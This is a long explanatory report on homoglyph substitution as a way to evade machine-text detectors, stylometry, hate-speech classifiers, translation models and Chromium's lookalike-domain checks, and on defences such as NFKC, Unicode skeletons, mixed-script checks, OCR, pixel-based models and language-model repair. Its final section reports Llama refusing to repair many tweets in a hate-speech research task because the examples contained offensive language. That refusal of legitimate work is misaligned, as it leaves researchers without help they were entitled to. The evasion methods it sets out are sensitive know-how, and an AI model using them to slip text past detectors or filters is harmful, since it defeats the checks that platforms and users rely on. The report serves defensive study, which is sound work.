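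The classifier still caught 59% of the altered texts, but this isn't evidence of robustness if the main reason is its tendency to answer "machine". The study didn't test this explanation by putting homoglyphs in human texts and checking whether the classifier flagged about 59% of those too. A stricter cut-off stopped the classifier from falsely flagging human texts, but it then caught only 1.2% of ordinary machine-written texts.

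### Disguising a person's style

Researchers use stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, to try to identify a person from habits such as how often they use common words. Homoglyph swaps could distort those counts because word-counting programs treat a word with a swapped character as a different word. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (Dilworth, 2026) proposes that people use these swaps to protect their anonymity.

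The test used the "imposters" method from stylo, a package for the programming language R. The method repeatedly compares a disputed text with writing by the suspected author and by other people, using a different random selection of features each time. The score is the share of rounds in which the suspected author's writing is the closest match. Dilworth treats scores above 0.5 as successful identifications and those between about 0.39 and 0.63 as uncertain.

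The method no longer identified the author when 37.5% of the words contained a homoglyph. Changing 25% of the words was not enough, and changing more than 50% made little further difference. It hardly mattered whether the swaps affected vowels or consonants.

However, the test text was one sentence of eight words: "Privacy for the weak, transparency for the powerful." The 37.5% threshold means three words, and 25% means two. Imposters comparisons normally use much longer texts, because eight words contain little evidence of anyone's writing habits. Dilworth also doesn't describe the writing that the sentence was compared with. There is no direct support for the suggestion that altering about 38 words would disguise a text of 101 words.

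The experiment shows that homoglyphs can disrupt this software's calculations, but not how well they would hide the author of an essay or a series of posts.

A swap that defeats the word counts can still leave a new clue. Few people write English with scattered Cyrillic letters, so an investigator could link several anonymous posts by that habit alone. *Occluded Oculus* (2026), which also proposes a way to obscure writing style, acknowledges that normalisation weakens the disguise, but adds that cleaning can remove genuine signs of style. An investigator can avoid most of that loss by analysing a cleaned copy alongside the original.

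### A disguise that is easy to find

Despite these results, mixed-script text can be easy to detect. Wolff and Wolff noticed that Google Docs underlined some of their altered words as spelling mistakes. Cleaning the text also works well in tests. For example, using a table of lookalikes reduced evasion from 41% to 2% in the October 2026 test.

This is a good argument against relying on homoglyphs as a disguise, but it only applies where somebody checks for them. The open-source detectors in these studies generally didn't clean the text first. Commercial companies rarely publish how they process text. GPTZero's steady result in RAID suggests that it cleaned its input or had trained on such text, though Dugan and colleagues don't establish which. Originality evidently did neither effectively in 2024. Dilworth cites a 2017 study in which Turnitin, a plagiarism checker used by many universities,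 could still find the sources of copied passages after homoglyph swaps. That study tested text matching, so it doesn't show how Turnitin's detector of machine writing would perform.

The online version of GLTR rejected many foreign characters, including Cyrillic ones. Wolff and Wolff used "é" instead, and the tool's display still shifted towards the pattern typical of human writing. Rejecting Cyrillic would also block any text that quotes a Russian name in its original script.

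### When the characters are innocent

Unusual characters have many ordinary causes. Creo and Pudasaini point out that scientific articles often contain Greek symbols, which a detector shouldn't treat as signs of an attack. A student who switches between a Bulgarian and an English keyboard may type a Cyrillic "а" without noticing, and text copied from a scanned document may contain wrongly recognised letters.

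*Attacking Only Half the Data* provides the best evidence on what could happen to such writers, because it added homoglyphs to human texts as well as machine-written ones. It used cut-offs that flagged about 1% of unaltered human texts. The table covers six of the nine detectors.

| Detector | Machine texts caught, unaltered | Machine texts caught, altered | Human texts flagged, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
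| Lastde | 41% | 69% | 71% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 | 38% | 61% | 70% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 XL | 58% | 23% | 13% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo | 69% | 8% | 1% |
| Binoculars | 74% | 16% | 0% |
| RADAR | 24% | 0% | 0% |

The other three detectors flagged none of the altered human texts. Lastde and the GPT-2 version of Fast-DetectGPT appear to improve when judged only on the machine-written texts, but they flagged an even larger share of the human ones, so they were in effect detecting homoglyphs.

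Fast-DetectGPT could miss machine-written texts or flag human ones, depending on the language model it used to measure predictability. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo share a tokeniser, so the way it splits altered words can't explain the difference between their results. With a pair of larger Falcon models, Fast-DetectGPT became more accurate on unaltered texts but flagged 23% of altered human texts as machine-written.

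Dilworth notes that RAID, which supplied these writers' altered texts, replaced every character that had an indistinguishable counterpart. The 70% and 71% figures therefore don't apply to an essay with one stray Cyrillic letter or a few Greek symbols, and no study covered here measures the risk in that case.

Someone accused on the basis of a detector's score can ask for a second run on a cleaned copy. If the verdict changes, the first score probably depended on the characters and is weak evidence of who wrote the text. If it stays the same, the detector can still be wrong for other reasons, as it was for the human-written abstracts. The foreign letters show at most that a person or program altered the text, which someone might do to protect their privacy. Dugan and colleagues oppose using detectors for any disciplinary purpose, partly because false accusations can do harm.

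## Can normalisation and character tables undo the swap?

Each letter in "peace" has a Cyrillic lookalike (р, е, а, с, е). A writer can swap or keep each letter independently, which gives 2⁵ = 32 spellings, including the plain word. The other 31 look the same on screen. A filter using a list of forbidden spellings would need all 31, but a filter could instead recover the plain word from any of them by converting four characters: р to p, е to e, а to a and с to c.

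The gap grows with the number of lookalikes. If the first letter of a word has k₁ lookalikes, the second k₂ and so on, the number of disguised spellings is

(1 + k₁) × (1 + k₂) × … × (1 + kₙ) − 1

If each letter has three lookalikes, "peace" has 4⁵ − 1 = 1,023 disguised spellings. A conversion table with 12 lines, three for each of the four different letters, restores all of them, and also restores disguised spellings of "cape" and "pace".

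Converting characters works much better than listing spellings, and it raised the F1 of all seven detectors that Cooper and colleagues tested. Deciding which characters belong in the table and which text to convert is harder.

### What NFKC converts

Developers can get one conversion ready-made, because most programming languages offer NFKC normalisation as a standard function.

| Text | After NFKC |
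|---|---|
| ｐｅａｃｅ (full-width) | peace |
| 𝐩𝐞𝐚𝐜𝐞 (mathematical bold) | peace |
| pеace (first "e" Cyrillic) | pеace, still with the Cyrillic letter |
| реасе (all Cyrillic) | реасе, still all Cyrillic |
| 2⁵ − 1 | 25 − 1 |
| 1½ cups | 11⁄2 cups |

NFKC repairs only the two styled words, and the last two rows show that it damages legitimate text. The calculation at the start of this section would give 24 instead of 31, and 1½ cups in a recipe would become 11/2 cups. A formula that uses bold **v** for a vector and plain v for its length would lose the distinction if the writer had typed the bold letter as a Unicode mathematical character. These changes matter little in a hate-speech filter that normalises a temporary copy, but they could ruin a question to a chatbot.

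NFKC and the confusables list also conflict on 31 characters, according to the developer paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. For example, NFKC turns the long s of old printing, "ſ", into "s", the letter it stands for, while the confusables list pairs it with "f", the letter it looks like. A program that uses both has to apply them in a fixed order, or the same word may come out differently.

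### Comparing words by their skeletons

*Unicode Security Mechanisms*, also known as Unicode Technical Standard 39, offers a way to find lookalikes that NFKC misses. Its current editors, Josh Hadley and Roozbeh Pournader (2026), describe a "skeleton", a string that represents the shapes in a word. It depends on the confusables list, which gives each listed character a prototype, meaning one or more characters that stand for its shape. The procedure has four steps:

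1. Convert the word to NFD, which separates accents from their letters.
2. Delete characters that are normally invisible.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype. A character that isn't on the list stays as it is.
4. Apply NFD again, in case a replacement needs it.

If the text contains letters from a right-to-left script such as Hebrew or Arabic, the program first puts the characters in the order a screen would show them.

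The table compares "café" with a disguised version that has a Cyrillic с, а and е, a separate accent and an invisible character in the middle.

| Step | Plain word | Disguised word |
|---|---|---|
| Start | c · a · f · é | с · а · (invisible) · f · е · ◌́ |
| 1. NFD | c · a · f · e · ◌́ | с · а · (invisible) · f · е · ◌́ |
| 2. Delete invisible characters | c · a · f · e · ◌́ | с · а · f · е · ◌́ |
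| 3. Replace with prototypes | c · a · f · e · ◌́ | c · a · f · e · ◌́ |
| 4. NFD again | c · a · f · e · ◌́ | c · a · f · e · ◌́ |

Two strings X and Y count as confusable if skeleton(X) = skeleton(Y), as is the case here. A website can use this test to stop someone from registering a username that imitates an existing one. A keyword filter can also compute the skeletons of its forbidden words once and compare them with the skeleton of each word in a post. It would catch all 31 disguised spellings of "peace" without changing the post.

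### Why a skeleton isn't repaired text

A classifier or translation system needs readable text, which skeletons may not provide. Hadley and Pournader say that people should "definitely not" use the mappings to normalise names, because the result can be a jumble of scripts. Every character of a given shape maps to the same prototype, which need not be the letter that the writer meant.

The digit "1", for instance, has the prototype "l", so "11 people" becomes "ll people". The French letter "œ" becomes "oe", which is harmless in most words. Each line in the list maps a single character, so the list can turn "m" into "rn", as older editions do, but it can't turn "rn" into "m". "Modem" and "modern" then have the same skeleton, "rnodern". That makes sense in a test for lookalikes, since many people would misread one as the other in a small font. But skeletons like this would be very poor input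 for a classifier, because the tokeniser would cut ordinary English words into unfamiliar fragments, as it does when someone inserts homoglyphs.

Skeletons also change when the Unicode Consortium revises the list. A site that stores skeletons has to recompute them after each update, and two systems can compare theirs only if they use the same version of the list.

To repair text, developers therefore need a narrower table that converts foreign lookalikes to ordinary Latin letters and leaves Latin letters and digits unchanged. Cooper and colleagues used such a script on the Cyrillic letters in the tweets they studied. But nearly all of those tweets were in English, and a platform also receives posts in languages that use Cyrillic.

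### What a Latin table does to Russian and Greek

A table that replaces Cyrillic letters with their Latin lookalikes turns the Russian word "сор" (litter) into the English word "cop". More often, only some of a word's letters have lookalikes, so the table creates mixed-script text where there was none. "Россия" (Russia) becomes "Poccия", with four Latin letters and two Cyrillic ones. A classifier trained on Russian would then have the same trouble with ordinary posts that an English one has with disguised abuse.

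Conversion damages names in the same way. If an English post quotes the poet Ахматова (Akhmatova) in the original spelling, conversion changes her name to "Axмaтoвa", and a search for it no longer finds the post. A table that maps the Greek letters ν and ρ to "v" and "p" would turn "νερό" (water) into "vεpό".

A character table can corrupt mathematical formulas even in purely English text. The pressure under a column of liquid is p = ρgh, where the Greek letter ρ (rho) stands for density. If the table replaces rho with the Latin letter "p", the formula becomes p = pgh, which uses the same symbol for density and pressure.

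Stripping accents causes similar losses, such as changing German "schön" (beautiful) into "schon" (already). It also doesn't repair "pеople", because the swapped letter is a Cyrillic "е" and not an accented Latin "é".

One way to limit the harm is to detect each post's language and convert only the English posts. But Twitter's language detection labelled most of Cooper's English tweets as Czech, so that step could fail on the posts that need repair. Another way is to convert only the words that mix scripts.

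### Mixed-script checks

Unicode records which script or scripts each character belongs to. A program can intersect these sets for all the characters in a word:

R = S(c₁) ∩ S(c₂) ∩ … ∩ S(cₙ)

Here S(c₁) is the set of scripts for the first character. If no script is common to all the characters, R is empty and the word is mixed-script. "Pеace" with a Cyrillic "е" fails because that letter is only Cyrillic and the others are only Latin. Hadley and Pournader add combined entries for writing systems such as Japanese, which normally uses several scripts in one sentence, so that ordinary Japanese words pass.

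A mixed-script check treats digits, punctuation and mathematical letters as belonging to every script, so a word in mathematical bold passes, although it looks stranger than one with a Cyrillic "е". Running NFKC first would convert the bold letters to ordinary ones, and the mixed-script check would then catch many of the words that NFKC leaves unchanged.

The standard also sorts names into six restriction levels, so a website or registry can choose how much mixing of scripts to accept. The examples below assume that the website or registry also permits only the characters the standard recommends.

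| Level | What it permits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. ASCII-only | Unaccented Latin letters, digits and basic punctuation | peace |
| 2. Single script | Letters that share a script | café; реасе (all Cyrillic) |
| 3. Highly restrictive | Also Latin with Chinese, Japanese or Korean writing | Tシャツ (Japanese for "T-shirt") |
| 4. Moderately restrictive | Also Latin with one other widely used script, except Cyrillic or Greek | Latin with Thai |
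| 5. Minimally restrictive | Any mixture of scripts | pеace (one Cyrillic letter); kΩ |
| 6. Unrestricted | Also characters outside the permitted set | 𝐩𝐞𝐚𝐜𝐞 (mathematical bold) |

The levels don't separate legitimate words from disguised ones. "Café" and the entirely Cyrillic "реасе" are both at level 2, and "kΩ", the symbol for a thousand ohms, and "pеace" are both at level 5. The standard's examples of level 5 include brand-like spellings such as "Toys-Я-Us" and "HλLF-LIFE".

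The levels are meant for short names and would be much too strict for a whole post. "Happy Новый год" mixes scripts, but each of its three words uses only one, so a filter should check word by word. Even then it will find legitimate mixtures, such as "Δx" in a physics question or "SMSка", an informal Russian word for a text message. Conversion would not change "Δ", which doesn't resemble a Latin letter, but it would still change the "ρ" in "ρgh".

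### Words written entirely in lookalikes

A mixed-script check can't find a word whose letters all come from one foreign script, but a writer can only evade the check this way if every letter in the word has a lookalike. paultendo counted 14 lowercase Latin letters with Cyrillic equivalents and compared them across fonts. The Latin "o" and Cyrillic "о" were identical in 44 of 61 fonts, and the two versions of "c" in 45 of 61. "Peace" can be written entirely in Cyrillic, but "hate" needs a rough substitute for its "t", because lowercase Cyrillic "т" looks like a small capital T.

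People do disguise whole words. About 7% of the altered spellings that Cooper and colleagues recorded consisted entirely of homoglyphs. Some of those may mix Cyrillic with other scripts, and the check would still catch these.

The standard describes a separate test for these words, which checks whether a word in one script has a lookalike in another. The test works in both directions, so it flags the English word "peace" because the Cyrillic "реасе" looks the same, and the Russian word "сор" because the Latin "cop" does. Hadley and Pournader warn that it will flag many legitimate words in both alphabets.

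They suggest using the context to decide. "Circle" is unremarkable in a web address that ends in .com, and so is its Cyrillic lookalike in one that ends in .рф, the Cyrillic ending for Russia. A mismatch between the name's script and the ending's deserves a warning. In a post, the surrounding words could provide the context. An all-Cyrillic "реасе" is suspicious in an English sentence, while "сор" in a Russian sentence isn't. A dictionary would also help, because "реасе" isn't a Russian word. Neither clue is reliable in a short bilingual post full of names and slang.

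### Finding lookalikes that nobody has listed

All these methods except NFKC and the plain mixed-script check depend on a list of lookalikes. The confusables list has about 6,565 mappings, according to paultendo, while Unicode has almost 173,000 characters. Its compilers found candidates by running programs over fonts and asking volunteers, including native speakers of various languages. They concentrated on characters that the standard permits in names, so characters used only in posts had lower priority. The list also cannot record that two different sequences of characters look identical, such as two ways of typing the Tamil word "shri".

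The gaps let writers try new homoglyphs, and new ones appeared in Cooper's tweets every year. paultendo, in *248 cross-script confusable pairs that no standard covers*, found more by comparing pictures of characters. Some pairs were almost identical, but others were much less alike, so adding them all to a conversion table would be unwise. For example, an Armenian letter and the Greek capital zeta scored 0.709 on a scale where 1 means identical pictures.

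In *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning*, Deng, Linsky and Wright (2020) trained a neural network to compare how characters look. They started from EfficientNet, a network already trained to recognise objects in photographs. They had no complete set of lookalikes to train it on, so they used the fact that two characters chosen at random rarely look alike. Each training example had three pictures: a character, the same character in a possibly different font, and another character. Training moved the vectors of the first two closer together relative to the third. They also shifted and distorted the pictures so that the network wouldn't rely on a letter's exact position.

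On pairs of characters, the network judged 91% correctly, compared with 64% for an older method based on how well two pictures compress together. Its average precision, which measures how well it ranks true pairs above false ones, was 0.97. (The paper gives the older method's figure as 0.75 in one place and 0.79 in another.)

A conversion table needs groups, not just pairs, because all the lookalikes of "a" have to lead to the same letter. Deng and colleagues therefore sorted the characters into groups and compared these with 1,313 groups from the confusables list, covering 4,666 characters. For each listed group they found the predicted group that overlapped with it most, and divided the number of characters in both by the number in either:

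Score = (1/n) × Σ |Hᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / |Hᵢ ∪ Bᵢ|

Hᵢ is a group from the list, Bᵢ is the predicted group that best matches it, and n is the number of listed groups. If a listed group has three lookalikes and the network predicts two of them plus two wrong characters, the overlap is 2 and the union is 5, so that group scores 0.4. The average score was 0.592, compared with 0.430 for a simple baseline.

That is an improvement, but a table built directly from these groups would still contain many mistakes. The 0.97 for pairs is consistent with this because one wrong member can make an otherwise correct group wrong. The risk grows across the whole of Unicode, where each letter has far more characters it could wrongly match. Deng and colleagues stress that high precision is crucial there.

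They then predicted 8,452 homoglyphs that the Unicode Consortium hadn't recorded. The Consortium's list had about 5,000 single-character lookalikes at the time, so accepting every prediction would have nearly tripled it. The researchers looked at a random sample of the predictions and judged that some were probably real. This makes the method a good source of candidates for people to check, particularly for Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, which the researchers say the list underrepresents.

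### Two letters missing from Chromium's checks

Web browsers have used tables of lookalike characters for years to protect users from deceptive domain names. Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, Edge and Brave, checks every internationalised domain name before displaying it. If a name looks deceptive, Chromium displays its Punycode, an equivalent spelling of the same address in plain Latin letters and digits that begins with "xn--".

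Browsers normally show a domain name in Punycode if it mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters. In 2017, *Phishing with Unicode Domains* by xudongz showed that an imitation of apple.com written only in Cyrillic got past the checks of Chrome, Firefox and Opera. Chromium's developers responded with a list of Cyrillic letters that resemble Latin ones. If every letter of a .com name is on the list, the browser shows the name in Punycode.

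Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rejected a similar change. "We can't go blacklisting standard Cyrillic letters", one of its staff wrote in *Bug 1332714*, arguing that registries and the owners of well-known names should deal with the problem. A commenter in the same discussion said Chromium's change affected about 2,800 of roughly a million internationalised .com names, or 0.28%. The commenter didn't say how many of them belonged to honest owners.

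In October 2026 Ian Muscat and Leanne Briffa of the project Have I Been Squatted reported that two letters still got through. One was the Cyrillic "ө", which they used in place of "e". Tom's Hardware's *Typo-squatting attacks with major domains are still viable* explains that "ө" wasn't among the 29 letters on Chromium's list. The rule only catches names made up entirely of listed letters, so it missed a name containing "ө" even though every other letter in the name was listed.

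The second letter was "ƙ", a "k" with a hook, which is also Latin and so doesn't mix scripts. Chromium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome* describes another defence for such cases, in which the browser strips accents from a name, computes its skeleton and compares the result with those of popular websites. This catches "googlé.com". But the hook isn't a separable accent, so stripping leaves "ƙ" unchanged, and SC Media reports that the comparison then misses it.

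According to IlSoftware.it's *Chrome non riconosce alcuni domini falsi*, the researchers registered 20 demonstration names, and their tests included Chrome 154, the latest version at the time. Neither letter is a perfect imitation, so an attentive reader could notice the line across the middle of "Ө" or the hook on "ƙ". The result shows that the checks have gaps, but the researchers didn't measure how many people the names would fool.

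Chromium's developers could add both letters, as Mynavi News' *Chromeで偽サイトが正規サイトに見える恐れ、特殊なUnicode文字で保護機能を回避* (2026) points out, though someone may then find another gap. "Ө" is also an ordinary letter in Kazakh, Mongolian and Tatar, so adding it might make more legitimate names in those languages appear as unreadable Punycode. The letter can pass for either "e" or "o", but a skeleton allows only one prototype for each character, so the table would miss imitations of whichever letter its compilers did not choose.

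Rules that accommodate one language can also let attackers exploit its characters elsewhere. *Down the Hiragana Hole* (Khamenka, 2025) describes lookalike domains that used the Japanese character "ん" to target cryptocurrency wallets, travel sites and cloud services. A ban on mixing Latin and Japanese characters would block these domains, but it would also block ordinary Japanese words such as "Tシャツ" (T-shirt).

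A browser has an easier task than a hate-speech filter. It compares short names with a fixed set of popular sites (just over 8,000 in Chromium's case), and it can show Punycode instead of rewriting anything. A filter has to interpret whole posts, with no such list of correct versions. It can, however, leave the published post unchanged and convert only a temporary copy for the classifier. The damage in the last column of the table would then affect only the filter's decision.

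| Method | What it repairs or detects | What it misses | What it damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden spellings | The exact spellings on the list | Every other spelling | Little, unless a listed spelling is also an honest word |
| NFKC | Full-width and mathematical letters, ligatures | Cyrillic and Greek lookalikes | Powers, fractions and mathematical alphabets |
| Accent stripping | Accented letters such as "é" | Cyrillic "е", and letters such as "ƙ" | Words that differ only by an accent, such as "schön" and "schon" |
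| Lookalike table, all text | Every lookalike in the table | Unlisted characters, and those that can stand for two letters | Russian and Greek words, names and formulas |
| Lookalike table, mixed-script words only | Partly disguised words | Words written entirely in lookalikes | Formulas such as "ρgh" and some honest mixed words |
| Skeleton comparison | Disguised versions of known words or names | Unlisted lookalikes, and words with nothing to compare them to | No text, but it confuses pairs such as "сор" and "cop" |
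| Mixed-script check | Words that combine scripts, without repairing them | All-Cyrillic words and mathematical letters | No text, but it flags honest words such as "kΩ" |

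## Can models read letters by shape or context instead?

A character table converts only the lookalikes listed in it. People can recognise an unfamiliar character because it is shaped like an "a", or because the sentence is about money and the word must be "bank". Developers have tried to give software similar abilities by having it work from pictures of the text or by asking a language model to repair the spelling. They have also trained models on text altered with lookalikes to make these characters familiar.

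### Drawing the text and scanning it

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts a picture of text into characters. To defend against homoglyphs, a program can render each message as an image, run OCR on it and pass the result to the classifier or translation system, which needs no retraining. A Cyrillic "а" looks like a Latin "a" in the image, so OCR software set to English should produce the Latin letter even if no list of homoglyphs includes the pair.

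Boucher and colleagues tested optical character recognition (OCR) as a defence for Facebook's English–French translation model. They rendered the 500 sentences they had altered with each of their four methods in the font Unifont, then read them back with Tesseract, an open-source OCR program they had fine-tuned on that font. This stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletions, and greatly weakened most of the homoglyph attacks. Tesseract misread homoglyphs more often than ordinary letters, so the protection weakened as the number of swaps grew.

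The defence also lowered the BLEU score on unaltered sentences by 6.2%, because Tesseract sometimes misread plain text. If that is a relative fall, a model that scored 40 would score about 37.5. On a platform where few messages contain homoglyphs, nearly all of this loss would affect honest users. The platform could limit the loss by running OCR only on messages with unusual characters, and Boucher and colleagues expect better OCR to reduce it too.

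The altered sentences had been optimised against the model without OCR, so the test doesn't show what an attacker who knew about the defence could do. Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) examined this in *When Vision Fails* and found that a few small visible marks on the letters could mislead the OCR. IBM's toxicity classifier, placed behind an OCR step, fell from 87.6% correct to 31.8%, although people could still understand the sentences. Readers can see these marks, so the result shows a general weakness of OCR but doesn't show that near-perfect lookalikes get past it.

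### Models that take pictures as input

OCR has to identify each letter individually, and it passes any mistakes on to the next program. A model can avoid OCR by working directly from the image.

The translation model in *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations*, mentioned earlier for its resistance to homoglyphs, works in three steps:

1. A program draws the whole sentence as a grey strip and cuts it into overlapping vertical slices.
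2. A small neural network turns each slice into a vector.
3. An ordinary translation model uses these vectors in place of token vectors and writes the translation in ordinary tokens.

If the font draws two letters identically, their slices are identical and so are their vectors. This design makes the model nearly immune to perfect lookalikes. In one example, the researchers replaced letters in a Russian sentence with similar Latin ones. The image-based model correctly translated it as "I'm going to tell you about this technology", while the model with byte-pair encoding (BPE) produced "I'm going to put my mouth in the dam of ecsta chhallogi".

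The table gives BLEU scores on unaltered text for translation into English. Each model learned from about 200,000 sentence pairs taken from TED talks.

| Source language | BPE model | Image-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 32.1 | 31.6 |
| Chinese | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| French | 36.7 | 36.2 |
| German | 33.6 | 35.1 |
| Japanese | 14.4 | 13.1 |
| Korean | 17.0 | 16.6 |
| Russian | 25.4 | 25.0 |

The image-based model was slightly worse for every language except German. With several million training sentences, it instead scored a point lower on German and about a point higher on Chinese. At the slice spacing that usually worked best, it took roughly twice as long to train as the BPE model.

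The advantage was much smaller on text that nobody had deliberately altered. The researchers also translated Russian patent abstracts in which 3% of the characters weren't Cyrillic, many because of scanning errors. The image-based model scored 10.5 and the BPE model 9.9. Both scores are low because the models were trained on talks, not patents, but the gap of 0.6 suggests that a few stray letters do limited harm to either kind of model.

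#### From translation to general language models

*Language Modelling with Pixels* (2022) applied the idea to a general language model called PIXEL, which learned by reconstructing hidden parts of pictures of text, much as BERT learns by guessing hidden words. PIXEL held up better than BERT against most of the ten kinds of damaged spelling tested. Its advantage was especially clear for lookalike characters when the task was to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. These results come from a single run. PIXEL is weaker than BERT on unaltered English. *MIXAR* (Hu, Tai and colleagues, 2026) lists average scores of 74.1 for PIXEL and 80.0 for BERT on GLUE, a standard collection of English tests.

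MIXAR, the researchers' own model, was trained on eight languages and also produces its answers as pictures, which another program has to read. The researchers replaced letters with characters from the confusables list, using only those that are true lookalikes in their fonts. With 10% of letters replaced, the MIXAR models kept 54% to 83% of their normal accuracy. Two text-based models, GPT-2 and a multilingual version trained on the same text as MIXAR, kept 26% to 56%.

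Despite this advantage, MIXAR still loses much of its accuracy when letters are replaced. On bAbI, a set of simple reasoning questions, the largest MIXAR model answered 34.6% correctly with unaltered text and 11.4% with 20% of letters replaced, compared with 8.0% and 4.2% for the text-based models. With half the letters replaced, MIXAR's accuracy was close to zero.

The font probably explains much of the difference between MIXAR's results and the translation results. MIXAR learned from text in one main font, with other fonts used only for characters it lacked. A substitute letter from another font may have a slightly different shape or width, and MIXAR's performance also dropped sharply when Hu and colleagues drew ordinary text in a font it hadn't been trained on. It seems to have learned what letters look like in one typeface, whereas a person can recognise an "a" in hundreds. *Robust Open-Vocabulary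 Translation from Visual Text Representations* suggests training with varied fonts and sizes, which might help.

In *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach*, Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025) drew each word as its own picture but had the model predict the next token as text, so its output didn't have to be read from a picture. When half the characters were replaced, perplexity rose from 139 to 485 for the image-based model and from 269 to 79,457 for a similar text-based one. However, the test assumes that the program divides an altered sentence into the same units as the clean one. A working system has only the altered sentence and might divide it in the wrong places before drawing the words.

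#### Speech systems

Developers have recently tried the same method in programs that read text aloud. *Pixel-TTS* (2026) compares two text-to-speech programs and measures the share of words that come out wrong, which can exceed 100% because a program can add words. The table shows this share as the probability of replacing a letter rises.

| Input | Words wrong at 0.1 | Words wrong at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
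| Characters | 26.67% | 119.55% |
| Pictures of text | 5.00% | 34.88% |

*Pixel-KWS* (2026) tested keyword spotting, in which a program detects a typed word or phrase in speech. Lookalikes in the typed phrase worsened the character-based version's results by 31.3 and 25.2 percentage points on two test sets, and the image-based version's by 11.2 and 2.2. The lookalikes included characters absent from the training text, so some of what the image-based version had learned about familiar letters carried over to new ones of similar shape.

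#### What the image-based models cost

A platform can't just convert its existing text-based model to read images, because most image-based models have to learn language from scratch. MIXAR's largest version has 477 million parameters, a small fraction of the size of the models behind chatbots. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026), which compares image-based and text-based models, found that the image-based ones needed more training for each new task. Those that learned the task kept more of their performance than text-based models as errors in the text increased, and could overtake them when the errors were heavy. A platform whose posts contain few errors therefore has a reason to keep its text-based model.

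One compromise is to extend an existing model to accept pictures as input. Yang and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Jonas Lotz and others that gives a large language model its instructions as text and the sentence to translate as pictures. Hu and colleagues object that this kind of extension makes training more cumbersome.

### Repair by a language model

Cooper and colleagues asked language models to rewrite altered tweets in plain letters before a hate-speech detector received them. Their 2025 study compares two ways of doing this:

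- In direct repair, the model receives the altered text, along with some examples of correct repairs, and replaces the non-Latin characters with the right Latin letters.
- In fill-in-the-blank repair, which the study calls indirect, a program first replaces every non-Latin character with an underscore, and the model fills the gaps.

Filling blanks doesn't depend on which homoglyph the writer used, since even a character newly added to Unicode becomes an underscore. But the underscore also discards the character and its shape, which a direct repair can still use. "Bаnk" becomes "b_nk", which could be "bank", "bunk" or "bonk". An entirely Cyrillic "реасе" becomes five underscores. The model can then use only the word's length and its neighbours, which fit many other words too. In about 7% of the altered spellings that the researchers had recorded, every letter was replaced in this way.

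#### Similarity to the correct text

To test the methods on a large scale, the researchers needed altered tweets whose original wording they knew. They took an existing collection of 31,962 ordinary tweets and replaced words with altered spellings they had found on Twitter. They could alter 29,846 of the tweets, since the rest contained no words for which they had an altered spelling. They used 1,100 of the altered tweets to write and tune the instructions, and tested the methods on the other 28,746. They then tested the methods on the 700 real tweets that people had repaired by hand in their earlier study.

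The table shows the average cosine similarity between each repaired tweet and the correct version, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Repair | 28,746 artificially altered tweets | 700 real tweets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fill-in | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fill-in | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Unidecode | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| cyrtranslit | 0.77 | 0.69 |
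| NFKD | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| None | 0.64 | 0.53 |

Real tweets were harder for every method, partly because they were more heavily altered. Unrepaired real tweets needed an average of 10.69 single-character edits to match their correct versions, compared with 6.20 for artificial tweets. GPT-4o-mini's direct repairs reduced the average for real tweets to 3.44. Llama's attempts to fill the blanks made real tweets worse by this measure, raising the average to 12.96.

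The comparison slightly favors the language models because it leaves out a table that converts letters by shape, which would have been their natural competitor. Unidecode and cyrtranslit, the programs it does include, spell foreign words in Latin letters according to their sound. They turn Cyrillic "с" into "s" and "р" into "r", so "реасе" comes out as "rease".

#### Effect on hate-speech detectors

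Cooper and colleagues then ran four detectors on the 700 real tweets, without training them on any of those tweets. The paper seems to number the detectors differently in different tables, so this report labels them with letters. The figures are F1 scores.

| Detector | No repair | Llama, direct | GPT-4o-mini, fill-in | GPT-4o-mini, direct | Repair by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
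| B | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| D | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

GPT-4o-mini's direct repair helped the detectors almost as much as repair by hand. The remaining gap between 0.69 and a perfect score has little to do with homoglyphs. Flagging every tweet would still score higher than detector C. Llama's fill-in repairs made three of the four detectors worse. None of the existing tools raised any detector's score above 0.52, which detector A reached without repair.

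A simple table of shapes does much better than those tools. The script from the 2023 study, which converted only Cyrillic lookalikes, had already raised the two best detectors to 0.67 and 0.65, so GPT-4o-mini gained at most a few hundredths over a method that needs very little computation. A language model should be more useful for text with rarer characters, but tweets found by searching for Cyrillic lookalikes can't be used to measure how much more.

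#### Mistakes, refusals and cost

The repair model may change more than the homoglyphs. In a sample of 200 tweets, both GPT-4o-mini and Llama sometimes censored swear words when repairing them directly. In one tweet, GPT-4o-mini replaced a lookalike of "c" in a swear word with an asterisk all six times the word occurred. A tweet repaired this way is very similar to the correct version overall, but the word most useful for detection is still disguised. When filling blanks, GPT-4o-mini left at least one underscore in 15 of the 200 tweets and Llama in 20, mostly in hashtags, where people often use real underscores instead of spaces.

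Llama also refused some requests. The researchers tested each method with 40 sets of examples. Llama refused to repair more than 10% of the tweets with 12 of the sets for fill-in repair and with eight for direct repair. With the worst set, it refused 95.10%. Refusals usually occurred when an example contained offensive language, which is hard to avoid in hate-speech detection. GPT-4o-mini never refused in these tests.

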